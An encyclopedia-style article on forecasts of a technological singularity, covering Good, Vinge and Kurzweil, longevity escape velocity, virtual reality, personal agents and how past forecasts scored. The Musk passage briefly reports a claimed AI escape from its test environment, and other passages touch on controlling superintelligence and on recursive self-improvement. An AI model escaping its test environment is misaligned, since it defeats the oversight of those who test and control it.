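# Predicted near-term social effects of a technological singularity

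## What the singularity is and what it is said to bring first

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to foresee or control. Mathematicians and physicists use the word for a point where a model stops giving usable answers because some quantity in it becomes infinite, such as the centre of a black hole. Writers on technology adopted the term in the second half of the twentieth century, and the heads of several AI companies have recently applied it to the present.

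Much of the writing on the singularity is about its later stages, when there would be superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, and about whether people could control or survive it. Some forecasters have also predicted how ordinary life would change first. They expect people to live much longer, perhaps without a fixed limit. They also expect computer-generated surroundings to become a normal place to spend the day, and each person to have software that buys, books and negotiates for them. Such effects count as near-term if they come in the run-up to a singularity or within a decade or two after it. Whether an effect is near-term therefore depends on the date of the singularity, and that date depends on which of three meanings of the term a forecaster uses.

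### Three meanings of the word

The British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and the better machine could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

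The explosion needs a further premise, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky spelled out in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI (2007). Each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If k is that average, a single improvement leads to 1 + k + k² + … improvements in all. If k is 0.9, the total is 10 and the process stops, leaving a better machine but no explosion. If k is 1.1, the total is unbounded and growth continues until it reaches a physical limit. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. Good's definition of the machine does not fix the value of k, so one can accept the definition and still doubt the explosion.

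The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, accepted Good's idea of runaway machine intelligence but was more concerned with how it would affect people's ability to predict the future. He defined the singularity as the moment when "our models must be discarded" and the world begins to run by new rules. He argued that animals solve new problems about as fast as natural selection does, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run through the possibilities in their heads. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would be to us roughly what we are to animals, and we could not forecast what they would do, just as animals cannot forecast human affairs. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had met this difficulty first, because their careful extrapolations kept ending in "an opaque wall across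 the future".

Vinge held that the singularity required an intelligence greater than ours, and he listed four routes to one: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if the singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030. He noted that John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human history as early as the 1950s, but apparently with ordinary technical progress in mind.

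The inventor Ray Kurzweil sees the singularity as a period in the exponential growth of technology. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he dated it to 2045 based on his law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies grow exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps that date and predicts human-level AI in 2029, according to Sarosiek's critical review, *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* (2025).

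*Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), an exchange between Kurzweil and the philosopher Max More, shows how far this view is from Vinge's wall. More distinguished the singularity as a "wall", past which nobody can say anything useful, from the singularity as a "surge", a fast but continuous change in the human condition. Kurzweil favored the surge. He pointed out that an exponential curve never reaches an infinite rate of change and only looks infinite to someone who cannot keep up. He also expected people to enhance their own minds along the way, so that somebody would always understand the changes under way, even if that somebody was a superintelligence.

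### The three predictions

Kurzweil's claim about lifespan is the most exact of the three. One heading in his 2024 book reads "Diligent People Will Achieve Longevity Escape Velocity by Around 2030". Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds at least a year to a person's remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. "Diligent" limits the claim to people who look after their health and take up new treatments, so it is not a forecast of average life expectancy. According to Sarosiek's description of the book, Kurzweil expects that gene editing and nanobots (microscopic robots working inside the body) will later be able to repair tissue indefinitely, and he treats death as a technical problem.

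Others have made versions of this forecast. Vinge thought immortality would be achievable if the singularity went as well as anyone could hope. More thought it fairly likely that "superlongevity" would arrive before superintelligence. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written of AI greatly speeding up medicine. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, makes a milder forecast. He expects the public to feel the benefits of AI first in health, according to the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Forecasters who agree that AI will improve health may still disagree widely about whether it will bring escape velocity.

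In his 2005 book, Kurzweil predicted that virtual reality would arrive in two steps. Around 2010, glasses and contact lenses would project images directly onto the retina. Around 2030, nanobots in the brain would block signals from the real senses and replace them with signals for a virtual place. People would then meet in such places for everything from business negotiations to sex. Vinge had considered some of this hardware in 1993, though as a way to raise human intelligence, not for daily life in a simulated world. He estimated that a link into the optic nerve could carry about a million bits a second, but it would require detailed knowledge of how vision is wired and a huge number of precisely placed electrodes.

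Kurzweil predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that by 2009 most routine transactions, such as purchases and travel bookings, would take place between a human and a "virtual personality". This description fits an automated sales clerk at least as well as an agent working for the buyer. Vinge came closer to the second idea when he asked readers to imagine "a willing slave, who has 1000 times your capabilities in every way", but he gave a reason to doubt that anyone would get one. He argued that rules strict enough to make such a machine safe would also make it less able than an unrestricted machine, and that human competition would favour the unrestricted one. By 2026 AI agents were already products. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Hassabis treats them as a "practice run" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of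 the human mind.

### What comes before and what comes after

Vinge distinguished signs that the singularity was approaching from its consequences. Among the signs, or "symptoms", he expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work until "true technological unemployment" arrived. An ever smaller elite would do the productive work. Ideas would also spread faster. When he began writing, a radical idea took decades to sink into the culture. By 1993, he estimated, it took about eighteen months, though he acknowledged that this impression might just reflect his age.

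Vinge placed immortality after the singularity, along with minds that people could copy, merge, enlarge or shrink. But he thought a mind of fixed capacity that lived for thousands of years would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop", so an immortal would have to keep growing, and might eventually feel little kinship with the person it had once been.

Kurzweil and More expected long life to come before the singularity. Longevity escape velocity in 2030 would be fifteen years ahead of Kurzweil's date for the singularity. More also doubted that there was a single threshold, since he expected people to change in stages and at different times. The order affects how to judge the forecast. A forecaster who expects superintelligence first can leave the biology to it, but one who expects long life first has to explain how researchers will find the treatments with human minds and whatever lesser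 AI they have by then.

### Can anyone forecast past a singularity?

If Vinge is right that the singularity is a wall we cannot see past, detailed forecasts of life after it look impossible in principle. Yudkowsky made this point as part of a wider complaint about talk of the singularity, which he sorted into three schools: Accelerating Change (with advocates such as Kurzweil), the Event Horizon (Vinge) and the Intelligence Explosion (Good). The modest versions of their claims support one another: advances in technology speed up further advances, minds better than ours would make the future different in kind, and intelligence that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop.

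The strong versions of the Kurzweil, Vinge and Good claims contradict one another. The Kurzweil claim is that change follows smooth curves, so one can date future inventions fairly precisely. The Vinge claim is that nobody can predict the acts of a smarter mind, just as nobody can predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves without playing at its level. The Good claim is that progress departs from its old curve and accelerates to the speed of electronics. Yudkowsky gives the example of a person who describes the year 2099 by extending today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That person contradicts Vinge by predicting at all, and Good by assuming the old pace still holds.

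The objection applies much more to Kurzweil's picture of the world after 2045 than to his claim about 2030. Even if no one can foresee what follows the singularity, people can still foresee what comes before it, and Vinge himself forecast unemployment in that period. Max More added that the limit of prediction need not be fixed. As change speeds up, people can see fewer years ahead, but the limit also moves forward as they approach it.

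Some things may be foreseeable even after a singularity. A spectator who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still predict that it will beat an amateur. Similarly, someone with no idea how a superintelligence would halt ageing might predict that it would succeed, if halting ageing is possible and the machine's goals include it. Both are big assumptions, and the second is easy to overlook in the chess example because everybody knows that a chess computer is built to win. Vinge also treated some of the future as foreseeable. He wrote about immortality and merged minds, and he urged people to use their freedom to "establish initial conditions", which would be pointless advice if nobody could tell a good starting point from a bad one.

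Social forecasts are still possible despite this difficulty, but they are less certain the more they depend on what a superintelligence would choose to do. Forecasts about virtual reality and personal agents depend little on those choices, since people could build and adopt both with machines well short of superintelligence. Forecasts of lifespans with no fixed limit may depend on them heavily.

### The declarations of 2026

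In 2026, several leaders of the AI industry said that the singularity had begun or was close, but they meant different things by the term.

Hassabis closed Google's developer conference on 19 May with the line "We’re at the foothills of the singularity". He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he chose the line deliberately. He places the singularity itself in the future and ties it to AGI, which he then thought could be four years away or less. 澎湃新闻 reports that by October he had shortened that estimate to two or three years. He expects human-level AI to start the kind of surge Kurzweil describes, with ten times the effect of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, or a century of change in a decade.

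Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July, "We're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explains the word as the point at which AI can improve itself, which is Good's meaning. But *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！AGI加速窗口已至*, from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Altman also said progress was gradual, not explosive, and that scientists were already two to three times as productive, remarks that fit Kurzweil's meaning better.

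By December Altman had apparently moved the event back into the future. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in a podcast released on the 6th he placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity". He described full recursive self-improvement, in which AI raises its own intelligence without human help, as a button that nobody had yet pushed, and he was not confident that pushing it would go well. He wanted governments to limit how far AI may outstrip people so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". His position combines Good's mechanism with Vinge's worry. The July and December statements are consistent if the first was about acceleration and the second about self-improvement, though Altman did not draw this distinction.

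Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, said in July that humanity was already in the singularity. 新智元 links the remark to a social-media user's list of recent AI feats, including the refutation of the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture in mathematics and an AI system's escape from its test environment. On 22 November Musk wrote that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", according to a news item that srmanuel (2026) reposted on a forum in *Welcome to the Singularity*. Taken literally, this would mean machines have crossed the threshold on which Good's and Vinge's meanings both depend. But Musk also wrote "Welcome to the singularity" about a claimed 25-fold safety gain in Tesla's self-driving software, and safer driving would not be a singularity in any of the three senses.

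The clearest definition comes from *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026), a lecture that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. He described the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep pace. He said the year had brought convincing evidence that this had started, and pointed to AI work in mathematics, drug design and running laboratories. He also said Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. Clark kept Vinge's idea of acceleration but left out his limit on prediction. He quoted Vinge's line about discarded models, yet told the economists to expect faster science, better health, more time with family, and serious danger.

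These differences change what "near-term" covers. If Clark is right that the singularity began in 2026, the decade or two after it ends between 2036 and 2046, and escape velocity in 2030 would fall in its aftermath. If the singularity comes in 2045, as Kurzweil predicts, escape velocity would come before it, and the near term would end between 2055 and 2065. A singularity in Clark's sense also would not prevent people from predicting what follows, because faster science does not yet involve a mind beyond our understanding. In 2002, More warned of a gap between having a technology and using it well enough to see results. Businesses had computers for decades before productivity figures reflected them in the mid-1990s. An announcement that the singularity has begun therefore does not establish when longer lives, virtual surroundings or personal agents will arrive, so each forecast needs its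 own year.

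## Why these effects are expected soon, and how earlier forecasts turned out

Kurzweil dates his forecasts, and most of the dates come from a single argument with four premises. The first is that the computing power a dollar buys grows exponentially. The second is that medicine, simulation and personal assistance are becoming information technologies, so they will also improve exponentially. The third is that new capabilities soon become products that ordinary people use, and the fourth is that such widespread use changes how people live.

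The conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion only a 41% chance. The premises also require different kinds of evidence. Computer prices, for example, are relevant to the claim about computing but almost irrelevant to whether people will want to spend the day in a simulated room.

### Cheaper computing

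In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) described two sources of growth in computing. Each generation of computers helps build the next, and cheaper computers attract more money into computing, which he expected to raise the growth rate itself. As evidence, he plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year.

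Kurzweil then extended the law to technical progress in general, whose pace he thought doubled every decade. At that rate, a century would bring almost 15,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of its first year. Kurzweil, who also expected the doubling time to shrink, gave a figure of 20,000. This part of the law is much harder to test because engineers can measure calculations per second per dollar, but there is no agreed measure of progress as a whole.

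Computing power per dollar has kept growing, though more slowly than the 2001 essay implies. Kurzweil reports in *The Singularity Is Nearer* that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had roughly eighteen years earlier, in 2005. That is between 13 and 14 doublings, or about one every sixteen months. Doubling every year would have multiplied it by about 260,000. By his figures, growth was exponential, but the growth rate did not keep rising.

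Some critics think growth of this kind always runs into a limit. Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet II* names two physicists, Theodore Modis and Jonathan Huebner, who argued that innovation was already declining. Modis relies on the S-curve, the usual shape of growth with a ceiling, such as that of bacteria filling a dish. If x is the growing quantity and K its ceiling, the simplest S-curve follows dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K), where r is the initial growth rate. When x reaches a tenth of K, it still grows at 90% of its initial rate, and a plot of the data would look exponential. At half of K the rate has halved, and from there the curve flattens. With an initial doubling time of sixteen months, the climb from a tenth of the ceiling to nine tenths takes about eight and a half years. Growth that has been exponential for a long time may therefore not stay exponential for another decade.

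Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, agrees that each computing technology follows its own S-curve. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes in the 1950s, they looked harder for a replacement, and transistors and then integrated circuits started new curves. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes the fifth technology in his series, and in 2001 he expected it to end by 2019. He accepts that computing has a final physical limit but thinks it will not reach that limit until late this century. His disagreement with Modis is therefore about whether a successor always arrives in time. Computing has made four such transitions, all successful, which is encouraging for computing but is limited evidence for a general law of technology.

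Even a perfectly exponential trend does not give a date for the singularity. The technology writer Kevin Kelly objected in *The Singularity Is Always Near* that an exponential curve looks the same from every point, so the steep part always seems to lie just ahead. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered that he had in mind the event horizon around a black hole, past which it is difficult to see. This is a fair account of the metaphor, but it means the date depends on a threshold that Kurzweil chose. He picked 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote.

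### Paul Allen's complexity brake

The best-known criticism of the date came in 2011 from Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lays out their argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and researchers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain without fully understanding it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045 because of what he called the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a system like the brain, each new layer turns out to be more complicated, so each step takes more work than the last. In terms of Yudkowsky's chain reaction, this would mean that k falls as research proceeds, perhaps below 1.

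Allen also complained that Kurzweil's "laws" only describe past rates of progress and will "work until they don't". *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a post on the Al Fin blog, reprints parts of Kurzweil's reply, in which he compared his law to the laws of thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the gas as a whole behaves very regularly, and he thinks the same is true of inventors and their projects. The comparison is weaker than it looks because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from its molecules and repeat the experiment, whereas there has been only one history of technology.

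He also replies that the brain has around 100 trillion connections, but the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information. Most of the wiring must therefore consist of repeated patterns, and scientists need to understand only those patterns. The size of the genome does limit how complicated the design can be, but it does not show that the design is easy to understand. Even a short program can behave in ways its author cannot work out, and the genome directs the growth of cells without containing a diagram of the finished brain.

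AI Impacts thought Allen had given too little evidence to settle the matter, since "slow progress" and "far to go" do not establish whether researchers will succeed by a particular year. By 2026 part of his case was out of date. AI had refuted the Jacobian conjecture, and Jack Clark told the IMF that AI was speeding up laboratory work. Developers had taken Allen's third route, training very large neural networks, mostly on text, without the prior understanding of human cognition that he considered necessary. In an article summarised in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, Allen and Greaves had compared the problem to bird flight, arguing that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate how the bird flies. But people built aircraft without simulating birds, and AI developed in much the same way.

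Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, now looks far more reasonable than Allen's doubts about 2045. Kurzweil was less accurate about how researchers would get there. He expected detailed brain scans to guide the design of AI, but the neural networks of 2026 are only loosely inspired by the brain.

The complexity brake may still apply to medicine, because stopping human ageing requires an understanding of how humans age, whereas engineers can build aircraft without understanding how birds fly. AI might do the necessary biology faster than people can, and Clark cited drug design as one of its successes. But its successes in mathematics are a poor guide to how fast medicine will advance. A computer can check a proof quickly, while a treatment meant to add twenty years of life may need many years of observation to show whether it works.

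### Which technologies inherit the growth

Kurzweil holds that a field starts to follow the law of accelerating returns once it becomes an information technology. His main example is medicine. In his 2010 essay he wrote that medical progress used to be linear because it depended on accidental discoveries. It still helped to raise life expectancy from 23 a thousand years ago to 37 two hundred years ago and almost 80 today. Then biologists learned to read the genome. From 1990 the amount of genetic data doubled every year, and the cost of reading each letter of DNA halved. Kurzweil expected researchers to design treatments on computers, test them on biological simulations that improved every year, and use gene therapy to update the body's "obsolete software". By 2024 he put the fall in the cost of sequencing a person's genome at 99.997%, a factor of about 33,000.

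But sequencing is only one input to medicine. If reading DNA makes up a tenth of the cost of developing a drug, free sequencing would cut that cost by only a tenth. The remaining work includes recruiting patients and tracking what happens to them, and its cost has not fallen 33,000-fold as the cost of sequencing has. Simulations could replace some of that work, but someone would first have to show that simulated patients respond as real ones do.

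The computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil sees curves like Moore's law everywhere, from economic output to the resolution of brain scans. Kurzweil does exclude some technologies. He jokes about people who notice that razors have gone from one blade to two to four and ask where the eight-blade razors are, and says that razors are "not (yet) an information technology". The "yet" makes his claim of exponential growth in information technology hard to refute. If a technology joins the category only when it starts to grow exponentially, no slow-moving technology can count as a counterexample.

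A more useful test is how much of a product consists of computation. Personal agents are almost entirely software, so cheaper computing helps them directly. Virtual reality needs computing for its images, but headsets also need lenses and batteries, weigh on the user's face, and make some people feel sick. Of the three, medicine depends most on things other than computing. Kurzweil's record seems to follow the same order. A commenter on one assessment of his forecasts wrote that he tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology, but that his software forecasts were generally much better.

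### From invention to everyday life

An invention can take decades to come into general use. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories took roughly forty years to switch to electric motors. Replacing one big steam engine with one big electric motor brought owners little benefit. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor and arranging the factory around the flow of work, which required new buildings and retrained staff. Max More gives office computers as an example of a similar delay.

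Software can spread faster because people already own the device it runs on. Kurzweil reports that no translating telephone was on sale as of June 2009, and that by December translation apps were among the most popular on several kinds of phone. This is a reason to expect short delays for personal agents, but not for headsets, which people have to buy and wear, or for medical treatments, which regulators have to approve.

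Adoption also depends on whether people want the technology. Kurzweil predicted that most teaching and most meetings would be remote by 2019. The equipment existed well before then, but people preferred to meet in person. The COVID-19 pandemic made both forecasts true for a while in 2020.

Wide use of a technology also doesn't guarantee the expected effect on society. Kurzweil predicted in the 1980s that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998. Deep Blue did so in 1997, and people kept playing chess. He was further off in forecasting that by 2009 cheaper computing would have brought continued economic expansion and falling prices in almost every sector. Computing did become cheaper, and nearly every sector used it, but 2009 was a year of deep recession. Alex Knapp of Forbes checked Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and found most of them wrong, and The New Atlantis singled out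 the economic forecast when it reported his findings.

### Scoring Kurzweil's forecasts

Kurzweil strongly disagrees with that verdict. In a 2010 essay, he counted 147 predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He scored 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct" (he expected them to come true within a year or two), 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted people with no stake in the result to score Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he divided the forecasts into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each one as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. His *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013) describes the procedure. Eighteen people from the forum LessWrong and a Reddit group on futurology offered to help, and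 nine did. Each worked through the statements in a different random order, and together they made 531 ratings. A second group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, chose which statements to rate and made 204 ratings.

Under the instructions, volunteers could count any prediction that had come true by 2011. They were not to mark a prediction down for being obvious or give a vague one the benefit of the doubt. They had to ask whether someone who read the prediction in 1999 and believed it could have profited from it.

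In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 1999 forecasts about 2019. This time 34 volunteers made 3,078 ratings of 105 statements.

| Forecasts for | Who rated them | Correct or mostly correct | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 2% |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 24% | 65% |

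Much of the gap between Kurzweil's assessment and the volunteers' comes from how he interprets his predictions, which is probably not how a reader in 1999 would have understood them. He scored as correct his prediction that people would commonly have computers embedded in clothing and jewellery, partly because people carried phones in their pockets and wore iPods on their sleeves. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To get close to a dozen, he counted the printer on the desk and noted that newer chips contain several processors each.

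Kurzweil also defends forecasts that come true late. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. In a film Kurzweil made, a computer fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He would then lose the bet, but he argues that his vision of the future would still have been right, since his critics expected the event to take centuries or never happen. That defense is reasonable in an argument about where technology is heading, but less so from someone who, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, began studying technological change because he saw that technology businesses often fail by getting their timing wrong. A four-year delay would also matter to an 85-year-old waiting for longevity escape velocity.

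Readers of Armstrong's study pointed out several problems with the volunteers' scores. Raters may not have known about new products. Many of the predictions also depend on one another. Someone who is right about the speed of chips will be right about laptops and supercomputers too, but the study counts each as a separate success. Armstrong also listed the forecast that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel separately from the remark that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One rater marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half credit even though the change he predicted had not happened.

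The study also had no control group, so nobody knows what another well-informed person would have scored in 1999. One reader suggested a comparison with a book of predictions that a psychic published in 1998. Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment" and argued that even 30% was far above chance, since the forecasts were quite specific.

All the raters agreed that five of the statements about 2019 were false, and all five concerned virtual reality or its use in communication. Kurzweil had expected phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eyes, convincing artificial touch over the whole body, and projected visitors whom people could mistake for someone in the room. The best-rated statement was that there would still be a human underclass. Next came the forecast that people would use almost unbreakable encryption while databases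 recorded nearly everything they did, which was not at all obvious in 1999.

Some readers wondered whether Kurzweil is right about what will happen but wrong about how fast. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, his 2024 forecast of escape velocity by 2030 would come true in 2036, and his 2005 forecast of a singularity in 2045 would come true in 2085. But the same correction would move the computer in his 2002 bet from 2029 to 2056, a date that by 2026 looked much too late. No single adjustment fits his forecasts about both AI and virtual reality.

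### What internet experts expected of 2020

Kurzweil was not the only one to overestimate virtual reality. In *The Future of the Internet II*, a report for the Pew Internet & American Life Project and Elon University, Anderson and Rainie (2006) asked 742 people about seven scenarios for 2020. More than half of the respondents had been online before 1993. Respondents were invited and could invite colleagues, so the results describe this group, not internet experts in general.

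In one scenario, most people in "technologically-savvy communities" would be more productive in virtual reality on the internet than in the real world, but many would develop serious addiction problems. Of the respondents, 56% agreed, 39% disagreed and 5% did not answer. In another, intelligent agents and distributed control would remove people so completely from activities such as surveillance and security that dangers would go unrecognised "until it is impossible to reverse them". Here, 42% agreed and 54% disagreed.

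These figures are hard to interpret because each scenario makes several claims at once. Anderson and Rainie wrote the scenarios to provoke discussion, and many people agreed with one half of a scenario but rejected the other. In Elon University's *The 2006 Survey*, some people who commented on virtual reality accepted the claim about addiction but doubted the one about productivity. Ross Rader of the internet company Tucows doubted the whole idea, noting that people had been saying the same thing about virtual reality thirteen years earlier.

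In *The Future of the Internet III*, Anderson and Rainie (2008) surveyed 578 experts and 618 other participants. Their scenario for virtual reality was milder this time, with most well-equipped internet users spending some of their waking hours "at least partially linked to augmentations of the real world or alternate worlds". Of the experts, 55% mostly agreed and 30% mostly disagreed, and the figures for all 1,196 participants were almost the same. Autonomous agents were not among the eight themes in the report's summary.

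By 2020 the 2006 scenario for virtual reality had clearly failed. Millions of people began working over the internet that year, but they used video calls on ordinary screens. Whether the 2008 scenario came true depends on what counts as an augmentation. Most well-equipped users met the description if a phone map showing their position is enough, but very few did if it takes a headset or a virtual world. Pew Research Center noted that respondents themselves disagreed about this, and that some counted books and cave paintings as virtual reality.

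Several dissenters in 2008 now look well informed. The writer Clay Shirky expected data laid over physical space to succeed and virtual alternatives to it to fail. The researcher danah boyd thought people wanted to move around and stay in touch with friends and family, not to be immersed, and that phones suited them better. The majority was also right about phones, with 77% of the experts agreeing that a mobile device would be most people's main connection to the internet in 2020. The same experts did badly at forecasting immersive technology, which would have replaced people's daily routines instead of fitting into them as phones did.

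The agents scenario is impossible to score fully because it was about dangers that nobody would recognise until too late. If such dangers had existed in 2020, nobody could have reported them. By then software traded shares and recognised faces with little human involvement, and assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa played music and answered simple questions, but no widely used product could take a goal from its owner and then shop or negotiate on its own. The 54% who disagreed with the scenario were mostly confident that designers can keep control of their systems, and nothing that happened by 2020 tested that confidence very hard.

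### Do forecasters choose dates within their own lifetimes?

The programmer Seth Finkelstein dismissed the 2006 agents scenario as a bogeyman that is "always around 20 years away, whatever the year". Another suspicion is that people who hope for a technology predict it will arrive just in time for them to benefit. Kevin Kelly named this the Maes–Garreau law, after the journalist Joel Garreau and the computer scientist Pattie Maes, who had noticed the habit among colleagues hoping to upload their minds.

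The best-known forecasters fit quite well with the suspicion that people predict the singularity within their own lifetimes. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century, when he would be 84. The latest date in Vinge's forecast was 2030, when he would have been about 86, though he died in 2024. Kurzweil will be 82 in 2030, his date for longevity escape velocity. He would be 97 in 2045, his date for the singularity, and would probably need the earlier advances in longevity to live that long.

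Three examples prove little, because most adults might live to see any date they name within the next forty years. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used 95 dated predictions of human-level AI to test whether people tend to predict it will arrive shortly before their own deaths. Where they could find the predictor's age, they compared the predicted date with the person's expected year of death, and the predictions did not cluster shortly before it. Grace (2016) later reported an error in the paper, but it affected a different finding, that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's.

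Armstrong and Sotala did find a pattern closer to Finkelstein's complaint. More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. An event at that distance is near enough to attract attention, but the forecaster will not have to answer for the date for a long time. Kurzweil, by contrast, has kept the same date for human-level AI. He had settled on 2029 by 2002 and was still defending it in 2024, when it was five years away.

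## Greatly extended lifespans and longevity escape velocity

Forecasts of longer lives involve three quantities. Life expectancy is the average number of years people would live if the death rates of a given year stayed fixed. Maximum lifespan is the greatest age anyone has reached. The record is 122, held by Jeanne Calment, who died in France in 1997. Healthspan is the number of years a person lives in good health.

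Life expectancy, maximum lifespan and healthspan don't always rise together. *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024) notes that life expectancy rose between 1990 and 2019 in the countries where people live longest, while maximum lifespan stayed the same. Healthspan can also lag behind life expectancy. *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* (Blagosklonny, 2021) argues that doctors treat diseases one by one, which keeps patients alive longer while they are ill.

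Life expectancy can be measured in two ways. Period life expectancy, the usual figure, is how long people would live on average if this year's death rates applied at every age. Cohort life expectancy uses the rates that people born in the same year actually meet as they age. A woman born in 2000 will meet 2070's death rates at age 70, so if medicine improves by then, she can expect to outlive the period figure for 2000. Escape velocity concerns people who age while medicine improves, so the cohort measure is closer to what the forecasters mean.

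### The arithmetic of escape velocity

The idea comes from Aubrey de Grey, a British researcher on ageing. In *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004), he asked what would happen if death rates fell so fast that a person's remaining life expectancy grew as they got older. He called the necessary pace "actuarial escape velocity", now usually called longevity escape velocity. He compared ageing to jumping off a cliff with a jet pack, which only delays the landing unless it is strong enough to carry the jumper upwards.

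The necessary pace follows from a pattern that the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825. From about age 30, the risk of dying within the year rises by about 9% with each year of age, so it doubles roughly every eight years. The death rate at age x is h(x) = αe^(βx), where α sets the general level of risk and β sets how steeply it climbs. A 9% rise corresponds to a β of 0.086. *Eusocial reproduction selects for longevity* gives a fuller version of the formula, which adds a constant for deaths unrelated to age.

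Suppose medicine also lowers the death rate at every age at a constant proportional rate ρ per year. The death rate at age x in year t is then αe^(βx − ρt). Because people age one year per calendar year, a person's own risk changes by a factor of e^((β − ρ)s) over s years. If ρ is smaller than β, the risk keeps rising, but more slowly than before. If ρ equals β, the risk and the person's remaining life expectancy stay constant. If ρ is larger than β, the risk falls and remaining life expectancy rises each year.

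Escape velocity is therefore the point at which death rates at every age fall by about 8.3% a year, which cancels a 9% rise (1.09 × 0.917 ≈ 1). De Grey used 10%. The table shows what different rates of progress would mean for a 60-year-old with a 1% chance of dying within the year.

| Yearly fall in death rates at every age | Risk at 60 | Risk at 70 | Risk at 80 | Risk at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
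| None | 1% | 2.4% | 5.6% | 13.3% |
| 1.5% | 1% | 2.0% | 4.1% | 8.4% |
| 8.3% (escape velocity) | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

This progress would have to continue for as long as people wanted to live. Death rates would have to halve every eight years, and in thirty years people aged 90 would need to have the same risk of dying as people aged 60 have now.

If people's risk of death stayed at 1% a year instead of rising with age, half of them would die within 69 years. Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues (2026) did this calculation with Swiss death rates in *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*. If people kept the risk of a 30-year-old for ever, half would live at least another 1,759 years, but at the risk of a 110-year-old, half would die within a year. Escape velocity would therefore do little for people who were already very frail when it arrived.

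De Grey concluded from this that people who received the first effective treatments barely in time would probably live only 20 or 30 years longer than their parents, because they would spend many of those years close to death. People slightly younger would never become that frail. If death rates fell by 10% a year indefinitely, he thought, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

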